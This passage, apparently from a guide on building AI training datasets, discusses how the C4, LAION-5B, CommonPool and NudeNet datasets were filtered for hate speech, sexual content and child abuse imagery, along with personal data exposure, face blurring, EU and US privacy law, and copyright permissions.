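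FineWeb2 also draws on a narrow range of sources for many languages. In about 70 per cent of its combinations of language and script, more than half the documents come from sites related to the Bible or Wikipedia. A model trained on such text might learn to write about religious and encyclopedic subjects but not how people haggle or talk to their children.

Few developers of the largest models publish the mix of languages in their training data. *Toward LLMs Beyond English-Centric Development* (2026) estimates the mix by having models produce random text and counting how often each language appears. The method assumes that a model's output resembles its training data, and the researchers could check it only against the published breakdown for Llama 2. They also gave models the same school mathematics problems in several languages. Models that did well in English did substantially worse in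 other languages, even though the numbers and the reasoning were the same.

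## Discriminatory and illegal content

A team that collects more of the web also collects more of the insults, pornography and evidence of crimes that people post there. *What's in the Box* (Luccioni and Viviano, 2021) found hate speech and sexually explicit content in Common Crawl's archive even after filtering. Whether a team should remove something depends on what kind of content it is.

The harm done by slurs and stereotypes in a dataset depends on their context and how often they appear. If most captions about doctors mention men, a model can learn that doctors are men even though no single caption is offensive, so deleting individual items won't fix the problem. A slur may also appear in a news report about racism. The three researchers could safely keep a street photograph that shows a racist slogan on a wall, because their model only detects pedestrians, but a team training a model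 to write captions might want to remove it.

Degrading labels come from a dataset's creators or from a vocabulary they borrowed. For 80 Million Tiny Images, researchers at MIT fed nouns from WordNet, a large database of English words, into image search engines and used each noun as the label for the pictures it returned. Some of the nouns were racist and sexist slurs, which became labels on pictures of people. The creators withdrew the dataset in 2020 after outside researchers pointed this out. They said the pictures were too many and too small, at 32 pixels wide, to check by eye. Checking the list of nouns for slurs would have been much less work.

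Pornography made by and for adults is legal in many countries, and a team building a moderation tool may need examples of it. But possessing images of child sexual abuse is generally a crime, and every copy harms the child again, so a team can't accept any of these images in its dataset, even if it can accept a few stray insults.

### Word lists, classifiers and matching

A word list is the simplest filter. A program drops every text that contains a listed word, and anyone can read the list to see the rule. The program can't distinguish a slur from a discussion of the slur, and it misses hatred in polite language. Lists of websites work similarly. *Towards a Cleaner Document-Oriented Multilingual Crawled Corpus* (2022) describes the OSCAR text collection, whose creators took a list of about 3.7 million adult sites and pages from a blocklist mostly used to control internet access in schools.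 Such a list misses any site not yet added to it.

Classifiers trained on labelled examples can score items for harm as well as quality, and the team then removes every item with a harm score above a cut-off. A classifier can catch an insult that contains no banned word, but it also learns the labellers' prejudices. *Who's in and who's out* (Hong, Kohno and colleagues, 2024) cites research showing that hate-speech detectors are more likely to flag text written by African Americans.

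Classifiers also miss obvious cases. CommonPool's creators filtered out sexual text, but Hong's team later sorted the websites behind about 400,000 of its items and found 211 sexually explicit captions from adult and other unsafe sites. At that rate, the full dataset would have nearly 7 million. This is a low estimate because the team read only the English captions from those sites.

The standard way to find illegal images is to match them against known ones. Child-protection organisations keep databases of hashes of abuse images they have already identified. Exact hashes, like those in CommonPool's table, miss altered copies. A perceptual hash, such as the one Microsoft's PhotoDNA service computes, stays similar when somebody resizes or recompresses a picture, so it catches more copies but occasionally matches an innocent image. Neither kind can find an abuse image that nobody has reported.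 Some organisations use classifiers to look for new images, but classifiers can make mistakes.

### C4's list of banned words

C4's creators dropped every web page containing a word from the "List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene, and Otherwise Bad Words". Orr explains in *9 Ways To See A Dataset* that engineers at the stock-photo company Shutterstock wrote the list, which has more than 400 entries, to clean up the suggestions in their search box.

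The C4 team used the list unchanged. One member told Orr and Crawford that editing it would have meant imposing their own beliefs about what is bad. But by leaving it alone, they imposed the choices of engineers who had been thinking about search suggestions. Leaving the word "sex" out of search suggestions does little harm, but excluding it from a dataset also excludes sex education and court rulings on sex discrimination.

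The team also had practical reasons for using a public list. Careful selection would have taken a long time, and Google would not have let the team publish its own list. In the interview with Orr, the C4 creator called the public list "the best bad option" and the filter "boneheaded".

In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge and colleagues (2021) compared C4 with a version made without the word list. They sorted 100,000 pages that the list had removed into 50 groups by topic. Only 16 groups, with 31 per cent of the pages, were mainly sexual. Others were about medicine, science, law or politics. Some of those pages may still have been offensive, since an article about politics can contain slurs.

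Words for sexual orientation were the identity terms most likely to appear on removed pages. Dodge and colleagues read a random sample of 50 such pages and found nothing offensive or sexual in 22 per cent of those mentioning "lesbian" and 36 per cent of those mentioning "gay". Several of these were about same-sex marriage or dating. Most pages in this small sample did contain offensive or sexual material, but the list also removed a lot of ordinary writing about gay people's lives.

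The differences between dialects were larger. The list removed 42 per cent of pages in African American English and 32 per cent of those in Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2 per cent of those in White-aligned English. Dodge and colleagues classified the pages by dialect without trying to identify the writers. The program they used was trained on 60 million tweets and may be less reliable on web pages, which are often more formal.

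African American English made up a little over 0.1 per cent of pages before C4 was filtered and 0.07 per cent afterwards, when 97.8 per cent were in White-aligned English. The blocklist used for filtering worsened an existing shortage, which a better list would not have fixed.

The list also missed much of what it was meant to remove. Orr cites a *Washington Post* investigation that found pornography and white supremacist sites in C4, as well as more than 72,000 uses of "swastika", a word on the list. Dodge and colleagues recommend against using word lists to filter web text.

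### Whom CommonPool's image filter removes

A filter can treat groups of people differently even if its designers never considered those groups. Many dataset creators use OpenAI's CLIP model to discard images that match their captions poorly, and CommonPool's creators tested a version of this filter that keeps the best-scoring 30 per cent. Hong and colleagues ran it on the smallest version of CommonPool and checked which groups remained in the data.

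Captions with words such as "lesbian" or "transgender" passed the CLIP filter less often than captions with other identity terms. C4's word list had a similar effect, although CLIP, unlike the list, was not designed to detect offensive content. English captions passed 48 per cent of the time, more than captions in any other language, which is unsurprising because CLIP learned from English captions.

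The researchers ran Amazon's recognition software on 100,000 images and studied the roughly 11,000 that showed exactly one face. Before filtering, the software labelled 42 per cent more of these faces male than female. After filtering, the difference was 64 per cent. The filter was particularly likely to drop older women and younger men. Hong and colleagues call this "exclusion amplification", because groups that were already scarce became scarcer.

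The pattern doesn't hold for every group. A second test grouped faces by their resemblance to photographs of people who had stated their race. Images in the Black group passed more often than those in the much larger White group, and images in the Asian group passed least often. Within the Black group, 35 per cent of the images of men and 29 per cent of the images of women passed.

Some of these differences may come from the websites. If one group appears more often on sites with careful image descriptions, its pictures will pass the filter more often even if CLIP has no bias. The software also estimates gender and age less accurately for some groups than others. Whatever the cause, a model trained on the filtered data will have fewer examples of the people whose pictures were dropped.

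Stereotypes also affected which captions passed the filter. Captions with the word "career" or "technology" were more likely to pass if they also mentioned men, while those with "queen" or "valentines" were more likely to pass if they mentioned women. Filtering out poorly matched captions can therefore make a dataset more stereotyped.

### What a good filter leaves behind

Suppose a team has 5 billion items, of which 0.1 per cent are harmful. Its filter catches 95 per cent of the harmful items and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the rest.

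| | Removed | Kept |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful items (5 million) | 4.75 million | 250,000 |
| Harmless items (4.995 billion) | about 50 million | about 4.945 billion |

The filter removes more than ten harmless items for every harmful one because harmless items are so much more common. Even so, 250,000 harmful items remain, about one in 20,000 of the items left. Someone who read 3,000 of these at random would have only about a one in seven chance of seeing any harmful ones.

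The team could set a stricter cut-off. If the filter then caught 99 per cent of the harmful items but wrongly flagged 5 per cent of the others, it would leave 50,000 harmful items and throw away about 250 million harmless ones.

The items filtered out of C4 were concentrated in certain dialects and subjects. Losing 50 million random items from a dataset of 5 billion would hardly matter, but when losses are concentrated, a filter's overall error rate can be low even though a small group loses much of its data. A team can check for this by sampling the items it removed as well as those it kept.

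### The abuse images in LAION-5B

LAION, a non-profit, released LAION-5B in 2022 as a table of 5.8 billion image links and captions. LAION's leaders had known since at least 2021 that abuse images might get into its datasets, according to 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse*, which cites their public chats.

LAION filtered the links before release, using a model to compare the images with a set of keywords. David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory criticised some of the keywords in *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data*, an interview with Hendrix (2023). One was "underaged", a legal concept that an image model doesn't really learn. Thiel said LAION could have caught all the known abuse images during collection if it had consulted a child-safety organisation.

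Thiel started looking in September 2023, after someone outside Stanford had reported suspicious items and nothing was done. PhotoDNA accepted about five requests a second, so checking all of LAION-5B would have taken about 37 years. Thiel therefore began with the images that LAION's own classifier had rated most likely to be pornographic. Searching for images similar to each confirmed match then produced hundreds of thousands of new candidates. Thiel also used exact hashes and a classifier designed to detect unreported abuse images.

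Thiel's *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, published in December 2023, reported 3,226 suspected images of child sexual abuse material (CSAM), of which outside experts confirmed 1,008. Some had come from mainstream social media, according to the Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse*, so a list of banned pornography sites would not have kept them all out.

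LAION withdrew the dataset on 19 December 2023. LAION (2024) later complained that a journalist told it of the findings only a day before publication, though Stanford had known of the problem for weeks or months. Earlier notice would have let LAION take the links down sooner.

Cleaning the dataset was difficult because anyone could compare the old and new versions. If LAION removed only the links to abuse images, the comparison would show where to find them. LAION therefore also removed tens of millions of other links so that the illegal ones would be hard to pick out.

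LAION released the cleaned dataset, Re-LAION-5B, on 30 August 2024. Child-protection organisations in Britain and Canada had supplied about 16 million hashes, and Thiel had supplied more. LAION compared these with hashes it already had for its images, without opening any of the links, and removed 2,236 matches. One version of Re-LAION-5B also leaves out about 65 million items that LAION's classifier and keywords marked as highly suspicious. A stricter version, meant to exclude most pornography, leaves out about 176 million items.

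LAION says that 2,236 is an upper limit on the number of links to abuse images known to its partners, and that many of those links were probably dead. Thiel guessed that LAION-5B had contained two to five times as many abuse images as the investigation found, partly because about 30 per cent of the links the team checked no longer worked.

LAION's limit is weaker than it sounds because LAION used exact hashes, which miss altered copies of known images, and hash matching cannot find images that no one has reported. The two organisations' hashes produced at most 1,147 of the matches, so at least 1,089 came only from Thiel's list. A team that relied only on those organisations' databases would have missed nearly half of the links LAION removed.

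Cleaning the dataset also does not change the models already trained on the old version. Thiel estimated that there were probably thousands of models based on Stable Diffusion 1.5, and thought they did more harm than the dataset itself.

### Why creators can't look for themselves

A team that suspects a fault in its data normally opens some of the files to check, but Thiel told Hendrix that researchers are legally barred from searching for abuse images and must report any they come across. The details of the law differ by country, but checking such an image usually means downloading and viewing it, which may itself be a crime. Thiel thought this was one reason the problem in LAION-5B had remained a rumour.

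Hong and colleagues had the same difficulty with CommonPool. Five of the sexually explicit captions they found contained words such as "teen" and "schoolgirl", and they chose not to look at the images.

Thiel avoided handling the images by sending their URLs to PhotoDNA, which fetched and checked them. A Canadian child-protection organisation with permission to view such material confirmed the matches. A small university team can use the same approach, but only if one of these organisations or services agrees to work with it.

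The law is also unclear about accidental possession. Thiel said the relevant laws are mostly about people who collect abuse images deliberately, and nobody was sure how they applied to a thousand such images among nearly 6 billion. The legal risk fell mainly on LAION-5B's users, because anyone who had downloaded all the pictures almost certainly had abuse images on their disks.

### Discoveries in 2025 and 2026

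In 2025 the Canadian Centre for Child Protection examined NudeNet, a collection of more than 700,000 images that researchers use to train nudity detectors. *Child sexual abuse and exploitation images identified in dataset* reports that nearly 680 of the images, about one in 1,000, were known or suspected abuse material or otherwise harmful images of minors. More than 120 showed victims who had already been identified. The rate for LAION-5B was one confirmed image in nearly 6 million. The two searches used different methods and definitions, but failing to check images against known abuse material is clearly riskier when a dataset is built largely from sexual images.

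NudeNet had been available for download since June 2019. The centre found more than 250 academic works that cited or used it, or used a detector trained on it. Of the 50 works the centre reviewed, 13 had used the images and 29 had used the detector.

Companies have found such material in their private training data too. According to The Star's *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material in AI training* (2026), Amazon sent hundreds of thousands of reports in 2025 to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), the American clearing house for such cases. NCMEC received more than a million AI-related reports that year, up from 67,000 in 2024, and most came from Amazon. Amazon said it had removed the content before training its models.

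Amazon found the images by matching hashes, with a deliberately loose threshold that it says produces many false positives, so the number of reports is not a count of abuse images. Google and OpenAI also found suspected material in their training data, but all companies other than Amazon together made only a handful of reports. The difference could reflect how much data each company scanned and how loosely it matched hashes, as well as what the data contained.

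NCMEC said it could do nothing with Amazon's reports because they didn't include where the images came from. Amazon answered that it didn't have this information because it had obtained the data from outside sources. Keeping the original URL of every item and of the page it appeared on would make such reports far more useful.

### Does size dilute bad content?

Adding more data doesn't cancel out stereotypes, because they are consistent errors. Many of the dataset creators Orr and Crawford interviewed nonetheless hoped that a dataset's size would outweigh its bad items, an idea critics call "scale beats noise".

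Dilution also requires the harmful share to fall as the dataset grows. There is no obvious reason for it to fall if a team adds more pages from the same web archive and uses the same filter. Hong and colleagues cite audits by Birhane and colleagues that found significant rates of hateful content, stereotypes and racial slurs in LAION-400M, and also in the English part of LAION-5B, even though it has about five times as many items.

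The number of abuse images in a dataset matters more than their share of it, because each one shows a real child. Their effect on a model is less certain. Thiel's report, as quoted by 404 Media, says an image generator can combine learned concepts of children and sex, so the abuse images may not drastically change its output. But the report says they probably have some influence, and that repeated copies of an image reinforce the likeness of particular victims.

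This ability to combine ideas has led to a more drastic proposal to remove all images of children from the training data. *Dataset Filtering Provides Only Limited Protection Against CSAM Generation in Text-to-Image Models* (Koltermann, 2026) describes a test by Ana-Maria Cretu and collaborators, who tried more than 20 ways of detecting children in pictures and found about 94 per cent of the images that contained them. If a dataset had 100 million such images, about 6 million would remain.

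Cretu's team then trained image generators with and without this filtering and prompted them for a harmless substitute, children wearing glasses. The filtered models needed up to ten more attempts to produce such an image, which would slow down a casual user but not a determined one. When prompted for a picture of a mother, the filtered models stopped showing babies, as expected, but they also showed noticeably older women.

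### Losing the ability to recognise abuse

A model that never sees insults or threats in training may be poor at recognising them later. This is plausible because models trained without medical text failed medical exams in the experiment, but it didn't test abusive language. A model might still learn what a slur means from news reports and dictionaries that contain it, though filtering with a word list would remove those texts too.

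Ordinary benchmarks may not reveal such a loss. The C4 creator told Orr and Crawford that the word list probably didn't hurt the model, because most benchmarks don't mention sex. But the list might still have made the model worse at answering questions about contraception.

For legal content, a team can label doubtful items instead of deleting them. LAION gave every image a score for how likely it was to be unsafe, so users could choose their own cut-off. Thiel also used these scores to help find the abuse images. However, labels only help if users act on them, and the developers of the first Stable Diffusion models trained them on high-scoring images as well.

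An ordinary team can't keep abuse images as training examples. Specialists can build detectors for others to use, as the child-safety organisation Thorn has done. OpenAI (2026) published a model card for its own abuse-image classifier in November 2026. A team that collects sexual images itself to train a detector, as NudeNet's creators did, may end up holding abuse images.

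## Privacy and the use of people's likenesses

A picture can pass every filter for harmful content and still reveal something the person in it would rather keep private. The photograph of the woman in the rain, for example, shows that she was at a particular crossing on a particular day. Creators who scrape such pictures often reason that anyone could already see them. Jitsev, of LAION, told Orr and Crawford that "whatever you crawl publicly is publicly available". A creator of C4 disagreed, saying that people who post something online don't necessarily intend a language model to train on it and perhaps memorise it permanently.

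### Why public data isn't free to reuse

Much public information stays private in practice because it is hard to find, which legal scholars call practical obscurity. For example, perhaps thirty people see a photograph of a woman on a blog, and none of them know her. If a dataset then includes the photograph with a searchable caption and a record of where her face is in the image, she becomes easier to find, even though the dataset reveals no secret. Hong and colleagues cite the legal scholar Woodrow Hartzog, who calls the belief that public data is harmless the "public information fallacy".

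People also share information for a particular purpose. Under the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, whether a flow of information is appropriate depends on who sends and receives it, what it is about, and on what terms they share it. *Beyond Disclosure* (KC, Neekhra and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone who tells a chatbot about an illness to get health advice. If the chatbot later uses that information in an email to a colleague, it breaks the terms on which the person shared it, even though they gave it freely. The theory explains the objection well but doesn't settle every case, because people disagree about the norms. A street photographer might answer that anyone who walks down a public street can expect to appear in strangers' pictures.

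The woman in the rain didn't agree to the blog post, and even people who did agree to publication may not have agreed to any other use. One CommonPool caption names a high school student at an event for queer people. The student had given an interview and supplied the photograph for a news article, and probably never considered that the photograph might be used to train a model.

### European and American privacy law

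The GDPR covers any information about an identifiable person, including a face in a photograph on a public blog. Anyone who handles such data needs a legal basis, such as consent or "legitimate interest". Legitimate interest requires an organisation to show that it needs the data for a lawful aim and that the aim outweighs the effect on the people concerned. Stricter rules apply to data about health, religion, sexual orientation and some other subjects. These rules have an exception for sensitive facts that people have clearly made public themselves, but it doesn't apply if somebody else posted the picture.

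The United States has no general federal privacy law, and the state laws that Hong and colleagues examined exempt much of what people can find online.

| | EU | California | Oregon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal data on public websites | Covered | Largely exempt if the person made it public or it comes from widely distributed media | Much the same as California |
| Who must comply | Organisations of any size | For-profit businesses above certain thresholds | Organisations, including many non-profits, that handle data about 100,000 or more residents a year |
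| Sensitive data | Needs a special ground, such as explicit consent | People can limit its use | Needs consent in advance |

The exemptions in California and Oregon apply only if an organisation has reasonable grounds for thinking that the person lawfully made the information public. Hong and colleagues argue that nobody can have such grounds for billions of scraped items, because a crawler can't distinguish a résumé posted by its owner from a leaked one. Their argument is plausible, but they don't cite a court that has accepted it, and they concede that news photographs and open social media posts may well be exempt.

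It can be hard even to establish whether a picture was public when it was collected. One website that supplied 0.4 per cent of CommonPool's pictures now requires a login. If it already required one when the crawler visited, those pictures weren't public in the legal sense, but CommonPool's table doesn't show whether it did.

How these laws apply depends on who handles the data, so a dataset can be lawful for one user and unlawful for another. If the three researchers work at an American university, California's law probably doesn't apply to them, but it may apply to a company that downloads their photographs. In Europe the GDPR would apply to both, with some allowances for research. It can also apply to American teams whose work counts as monitoring people in the EU, though Hong and colleagues call enforcement against academics "murky".

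### Passports, résumés and hospital beds

To find out how much personal information CommonPool contains, Hong and colleagues downloaded its smallest version in April 2025. This version lists 12.8 million items chosen at random, 0.1 per cent of the whole, but more than a fifth of the pictures were no longer available. The researchers used software to read any text in the pictures, then ran Microsoft's Presidio program over that text and the captions to flag names, card numbers and similar details. Presidio often mistakes random digits for identity numbers, so the researchers opened the flagged pictures they were investigating and counted only what they could confirm.

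Researchers found images of credit cards with the holder's name and security code, passports from several countries, American driving licences and Social Security numbers in CommonPool, but didn't estimate how many such documents the full dataset contains. One Social Security number was on a military document that someone had posted from a social media account in the number holder's name. CommonPool's copy came from a different site, so deleting the original post would not have removed it.

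Other items exposed people who couldn't have agreed to it. One picture showed an unconscious child in a hospital bed, with the child's full name and condition in the caption. Résumés included the contact details of referees and the birth dates of the applicants' children.

Some information was stored in the image files themselves, where cameras can record the place and the owner's name without the photographer noticing. About 102,000 pictures in the sample had a location field. The researchers checked 5,000 of these and found exact coordinates in 28.6 per cent. About 6 per cent of the pictures with coordinates also had a full name. CommonPool's download script extracts these fields and saves them with the picture.

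### From 168 résumés to 136,000

The researchers counted résumés more systematically. A search for words such as "curriculum vitae" produced 3,634 downloadable pictures, of which 805 showed a legible résumé or cover letter that wasn't obviously fake. They then looked for the applicants online and confirmed 168 matches, accepting a match only if a public profile or news article shared at least three details with the document, such as a job title and a graduation year.

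Each item in the sample stands for 1,000 in the full dataset, so the 168 résumé images in the sample give a best estimate of 168,000. The count of a rare item typically varies between random samples by about its own square root, which here is 13. The usual 95 per cent interval extends about twice that far in each direction, from 143 to 193. Hong and colleagues used a wider interval because they were making several estimates at once, and each one is another chance to be wrong. Their range for the full dataset is 136,000 to 200,000, and the figure of "at least 136,000" is its lower end.

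The interval accounts only for sampling error. The count also leaves out résumés that the search missed, applicants without a public profile, and pictures no longer online, so the true number is probably higher. It is a number of images rather than people, since several copies of one résumé can circulate. The researchers found 20 of the 168 duplicated across image-hosting sites.

They estimated the number of pictures with unblurred faces in the same way. They found 854 in a random sample of 100,000, which comes to about 109 million in the full dataset, with a range of 100 million to 119 million. This range is proportionally narrower than the one for résumés because it is based on a larger count.

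### Face blurring and its gaps

Blurring faces takes two steps. A face detector draws a box around each face it finds, and a second program replaces every pixel in the box with an average of the pixels around it, which smears the features. Any faces the detector misses are not blurred.

CommonPool's creators used a free face detector called SCRFD. In their own test, it found 90.5 per cent of faces, but about a quarter of the boxes it drew did not contain a face. Amazon's commercial detector, Rekognition, found 93.8 per cent and drew fewer false boxes. Hong and colleagues think the creators may have chosen SCRFD because it was fast and free.

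To find faces that SCRFD missed, the researchers ran Rekognition on their 100,000 pictures. In 1,445 of them, Rekognition found a face and SCRFD found none. The researchers looked at all 1,445 and found human faces in 854, drawings in 357 and no face in 234. This method can't reveal faces that both detectors missed. It also leaves out roughly 1,500 pictures in which SCRFD found some faces but fewer than Rekognition.

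Most of the missed faces were small, covering less than 400 square pixels, or about 20 by 20. The pictures also tended to be darker than those in which SCRFD had found a face. Many of these people would be hard to recognise from the face alone, so 100 million unblurred pictures do not necessarily expose 100 million people. But some of the faces were large and clear, 52 of the 854 pictures came with a name, and 48 showed a child.

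Even perfect blurring hides only the face. Someone who knows a woman photographed in the rain might recognise her coat, and if the caption names her, blurring her face does very little to protect her privacy.

Users can also turn off CommonPool's face blurring by changing one setting, because the script downloads the original pictures and blurs them on the user's computer. Anyone can then use the table of face positions, which was meant for blurring, to cut out every face the detector found. The creators could have prevented this only by distributing blurred files instead of links.

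Leaving the blurring on seems to make little difference to how well most users' models perform. CommonPool's creators trained models on blurred and unblurred pictures and found similar performance on their benchmarks. The three researchers could probably blur their pedestrians too, but they would have to check that the model hadn't learned to rely on blurred heads to detect people, because heads at a real crossing won't be blurred.

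### Removing names and numbers

A program can find card numbers and email addresses by their fixed patterns, but it has to infer names and medical details from the surrounding words. CommonPool's creators didn't run a tool that does this, though doing so wouldn't have been simple. Presidio, one such tool, flagged names in 1.3 million captions in the smallest version alone, about one in ten. Many were false alarms, and others were the names of politicians, athletes or fashion brands. Deleting all those captions would discard a lot of harmless text and still leave any names Presidio had missed.

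Hong and colleagues cite research suggesting that when a team removes some personal information from a dataset, a model may memorise more of what remains. This risk doesn't justify leaving card numbers in the data, but it is a reason to check the trained model as well.

### Opting out and opting in

Deletion requests, opt-out tools and tables of links all leave the work to the data subject. Orr and Crawford point out that they also help only after creators have collected and shared the data. The woman in the rain would have to repeat her request for every dataset that uses the same web archive.

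LAION once offered a website where people could search LAION-5B by text to look for their own pictures, but a stalker could have used it to look for someone else's. The website is no longer online, though anyone can still run the code on their own computer.

Individual removal requests also don't work for datasets this large. Rekognition found a face in about 19 per cent of the random pictures. At that rate, the full CommonPool would have roughly 2.4 billion pictures with detected faces, including some drawings and false detections. If one person in a thousand asked for removal, the creators would have a huge amount of work, and everyone else would still be in the dataset.

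People who never hear of a dataset stay in it under an opt-out system but are left out under an opt-in one. Opting in also moves the work to the creators, who must find people, explain the project and keep records, as Sony did for its benchmark. A team that scrapes the web has no practical way to do this because it doesn't know who most of the people in its pictures are, so choosing to scrape largely rules out consent, whatever the team does later.

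Deleting the woman's row leaves earlier downloads unchanged, and a team that doesn't register its users can't tell them about the deletion. If the photographer takes the picture down instead, its caption and address remain in the table.

Models trained on the data are even harder to correct. KC and colleagues explain that a model doesn't keep a personal fact as a separate record that someone could look up and erase. Researchers have still extracted names and contact details word for word from language models, so personal information can remain in a model and nobody knows how to delete it cleanly.

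### YFCC100M and MegaFace

YFCC100M is a collection of pictures from Flickr. Its creators relied on Creative Commons licences, which came from the people who uploaded the pictures, not from everyone who appeared in them. Other researchers then used YFCC100M to make MegaFace, a face recognition dataset. According to Orr and Crawford, companies, governments and law enforcement agencies used MegaFace to improve face recognition and surveillance.

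One of YFCC100M's creators said the team should probably have dealt with the privacy concerns: "We only addressed them legally." The creator said nobody had known how successful the dataset would be, and added, "This is staying there forever."

This is one person's hindsight, and the YFCC100M team could hardly have predicted MegaFace in detail. But it could have asked how others might use millions of photographs of identifiable people, and might then have blurred faces, asked users to register, or forbidden face recognition in its terms. None of these steps would have stopped a determined user, but all were easier to take before release than afterwards. Once MegaFace existed, deleting a photograph from YFCC100M did not remove the copy in MegaFace.

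### Faces, voices and three kinds of law

Privacy law, the right of publicity and biometric law protect people against different things. Storing a pedestrian's photograph in a dataset is a matter for privacy law. If a company uses the photograph in an advertisement, the pedestrian may have a claim under the right of publicity, which covers the use of a person's likeness to sell something. If someone measures the pedestrian's face and stores the measurements to recognise that person elsewhere, biometric law may apply. In Illinois, for example, a company needs written consent before it collects a face scan, and people can sue if it doesn't get that consent. A detector that only draws boxes around pedestrians raises fewer biometric problems than one that tells them apart.

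The best-known dispute over faces involves Clearview AI, an American company that scraped photographs from social media to build a face-recognition database. Hong and colleagues report that regulators around the world found this unlawful, even though the photographs were public, and that the company received multimillion-dollar fines. European regulators applied the GDPR even though Clearview was based in the United States. The case is a warning to dataset creators, but the comparison is imperfect because Clearview's purpose was to identify people and most image datasets have other uses.

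In *Lehrman v. Lovo*, two voice actors sued a company that sells synthetic speech. They said they had recorded scripts believing they were for research or internal use, and later discovered that the company was selling imitations of their voices. In July 2025 a federal judge in New York dismissed their trademark claims but let them continue under a state law on the commercial use of a person's name, picture or voice. The actors had agreed to make the recordings and had been paid, but the dispute was over what else they had agreed to. A dataset creator who pays contributors therefore still needs to tell them whether a model may imitate them.

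### The draft European guidelines on scraping

In July 2026 the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, published a draft of its *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* and took comments until 30 October. The draft covers private organisations that scrape the web to train models that generate text, images or sound. It therefore doesn't cover the three university researchers, but the GDPR still applies to them.

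According to the draft, consent will rarely work as a legal basis, because a scraper can't find and ask everyone. It adds that the absence of a robots.txt file doesn't amount to consent. Companies will mostly have to rely on legitimate interest, and much depends on what people could reasonably expect. People can expect scraping if a sharing site is open to everyone, doesn't forbid scraping and tells its users that it may happen, but not if the site blocks crawlers and says that it doesn't allow AI training.

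Many cases fall between those examples. A 2015 blog with no statement on scraping fits neither, and CommonPool's snapshots go back to 2014. Hong and colleagues could date only 70 of their 168 résumés, but most of those 70 were online before 2022, when few applicants could have foreseen today's image generators.

The EDPB also compares two companies. One collects public voice recordings to build a voice generator and takes no steps to protect the data or prevent misuse, so it can't rely on legitimate interest. The other will generally pass the legitimate interest test. It trains a text model on openly accessible material that people clearly made public themselves, respects copyright objections, limits memorisation, names its sources and makes it easier for people to exercise their rights.

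Some of the advice is specific enough for a team to follow, such as leaving out pages behind a login, filtering out phone numbers by their format, publishing a searchable list of scraped web addresses, and keeping an opt-out list that people can join before collection begins. Letting people opt out before collection is better than letting them opt out afterward, but they still have to know that the scraping is planned.

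The National Law Review's *Regulating the Irreversible* (2026) welcomes the draft's acknowledgement of two problems that regulators can't fix: an organisation may not know what data it has scraped, and a trained model can't easily unlearn that data.

### Proposed changes to EU law

EU governments were negotiating new rules while regulators were consulting on the current ones. On 21 October 2026 the Council of the EU, which represents the member states, agreed its position on the Digital Omnibus package. KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026) reports that the Council wants the GDPR to state explicitly that organisations may use personal data to develop and run AI on the basis of legitimate interest. Organisations would still have to weigh the interests of the people concerned, and everyone would have a right to object.

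Training data could contain sensitive data only incidentally. An organisation that found any would have to delete it or, if that wasn't technically possible, keep it out of the model's output and away from third parties. The second option would be of little use to a team that publishes a dataset, because it has no control over other people's models, whereas a company that runs its own model can at least try to filter the output.

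The Council of the EU kept the GDPR's definition of personal data, as White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. But it proposed that pseudonymised data, in which codes replace names, should not count as personal data for a recipient who can't identify the people behind the codes. That could help a team that receives coded medical records, but it would help less with street photographs, because a face is hard to replace with a code.

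In February 2026 the EU's data protection authorities saw no need for the AI clause, according to *Unpacking the EU Digital Simplification Omnibus*, a set of slides from a professional association. The member states also opposed it in April but accepted a version of it six months later. Agence Europe reported their April position under the headline *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI*.

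Supporters say the clause would remove legal doubt. CERRE, a Brussels think tank, argues in *Making Data Protection Fit for the Age of AI* (2026) that this uncertainty has held back AI development in Europe. The privacy group noyb objects that the change creates "massive loopholes" (*AI: EU Member States approve "digital expropriation" of Europeans for AI companies*). Since many companies already rely on legitimate interest, the immediate effect might be smaller than either side suggests. The clause would mainly make it harder to argue that legitimate interest is never available as a basis for AI training.

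None of this is law yet. Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the Council's position, as Rudl reports in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026). The European Parliament expects to settle its own position in February 2027, and it can negotiate a final text with the Council only after that.

### A Danish bill on digital imitations

The News International's *Denmark moves to ban AI deepfakes shared without consent* (2026) describes a Danish bill, proposed in October, that would ban sharing lifelike digital copies of someone's appearance or voice without permission. The culture minister, Zenia Stampe, hoped it would take effect at the new year, according to B.T.'s *Kulturminister vil forbyde at dele AI-kopier af personer* (2026), but it still needed parliament's approval. Someone had already turned a picture of Stampe into a video without her consent. The ban would apply to sharing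 such a video, but not to collecting the photographs used to train the model that made it.

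## Copyright and licences

The copyright in a photograph normally belongs to the person who took it, though the person pictured may object to being in a dataset. The photographer's permission doesn't cover everything, because the person pictured, the blogging service that hosts the photograph and the dataset's creators each control something different. Dataset creators often mistake one party's permission for another's.

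### Four separate permissions

| Permission | Who can give it | What it covers in this case |
|---|---|---|
| Copyright in the item | The photographer | Copying, publishing and adapting the picture |
| Licence on the dataset | The dataset's creators | Using their labels and their selection of pictures |
| Terms of use | The blogging service | Fetching pages from its site |
| Consent | The woman | Using her image |

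Copyright begins as soon as somebody takes a photograph or writes a text, even without a copyright notice. It doesn't protect facts, so the three researchers may record that a crossing in a picture has no traffic light, but they need permission or a legal exception to copy the picture itself.

A dataset's creators can license only what they added. *The Data Provenance Initiative* (Mahari, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes SQuAD, a reading test that combines passages from 539 Wikipedia articles with more than 100,000 questions written by paid workers. SQuAD's creators may own rights in the questions, but Wikipedia's contributors still own the passages. Creative Commons, the non-profit that writes the best-known open licences, advises anyone licensing a database to get separate permission from whoever created its contents, or to mark clearly what the licence doesn't cover.

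Users easily miss the distinction between a dataset's licence and the licences of the works in it. *Towards Best Practices for Open Datasets for LLM Training* (Baack, Biderman and colleagues, 2025) reports that many people believe the text collection Dolma is openly licensed because the dataset as a whole has an open licence, although the texts in it do not. The same distinction applies to CommonPool's table of links.

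A website's terms are an agreement between the site and its visitors, separate from the copyright licences on its content. If the terms forbid downloading, someone who downloads an openly licensed picture from the site may break them without infringing the copyright.

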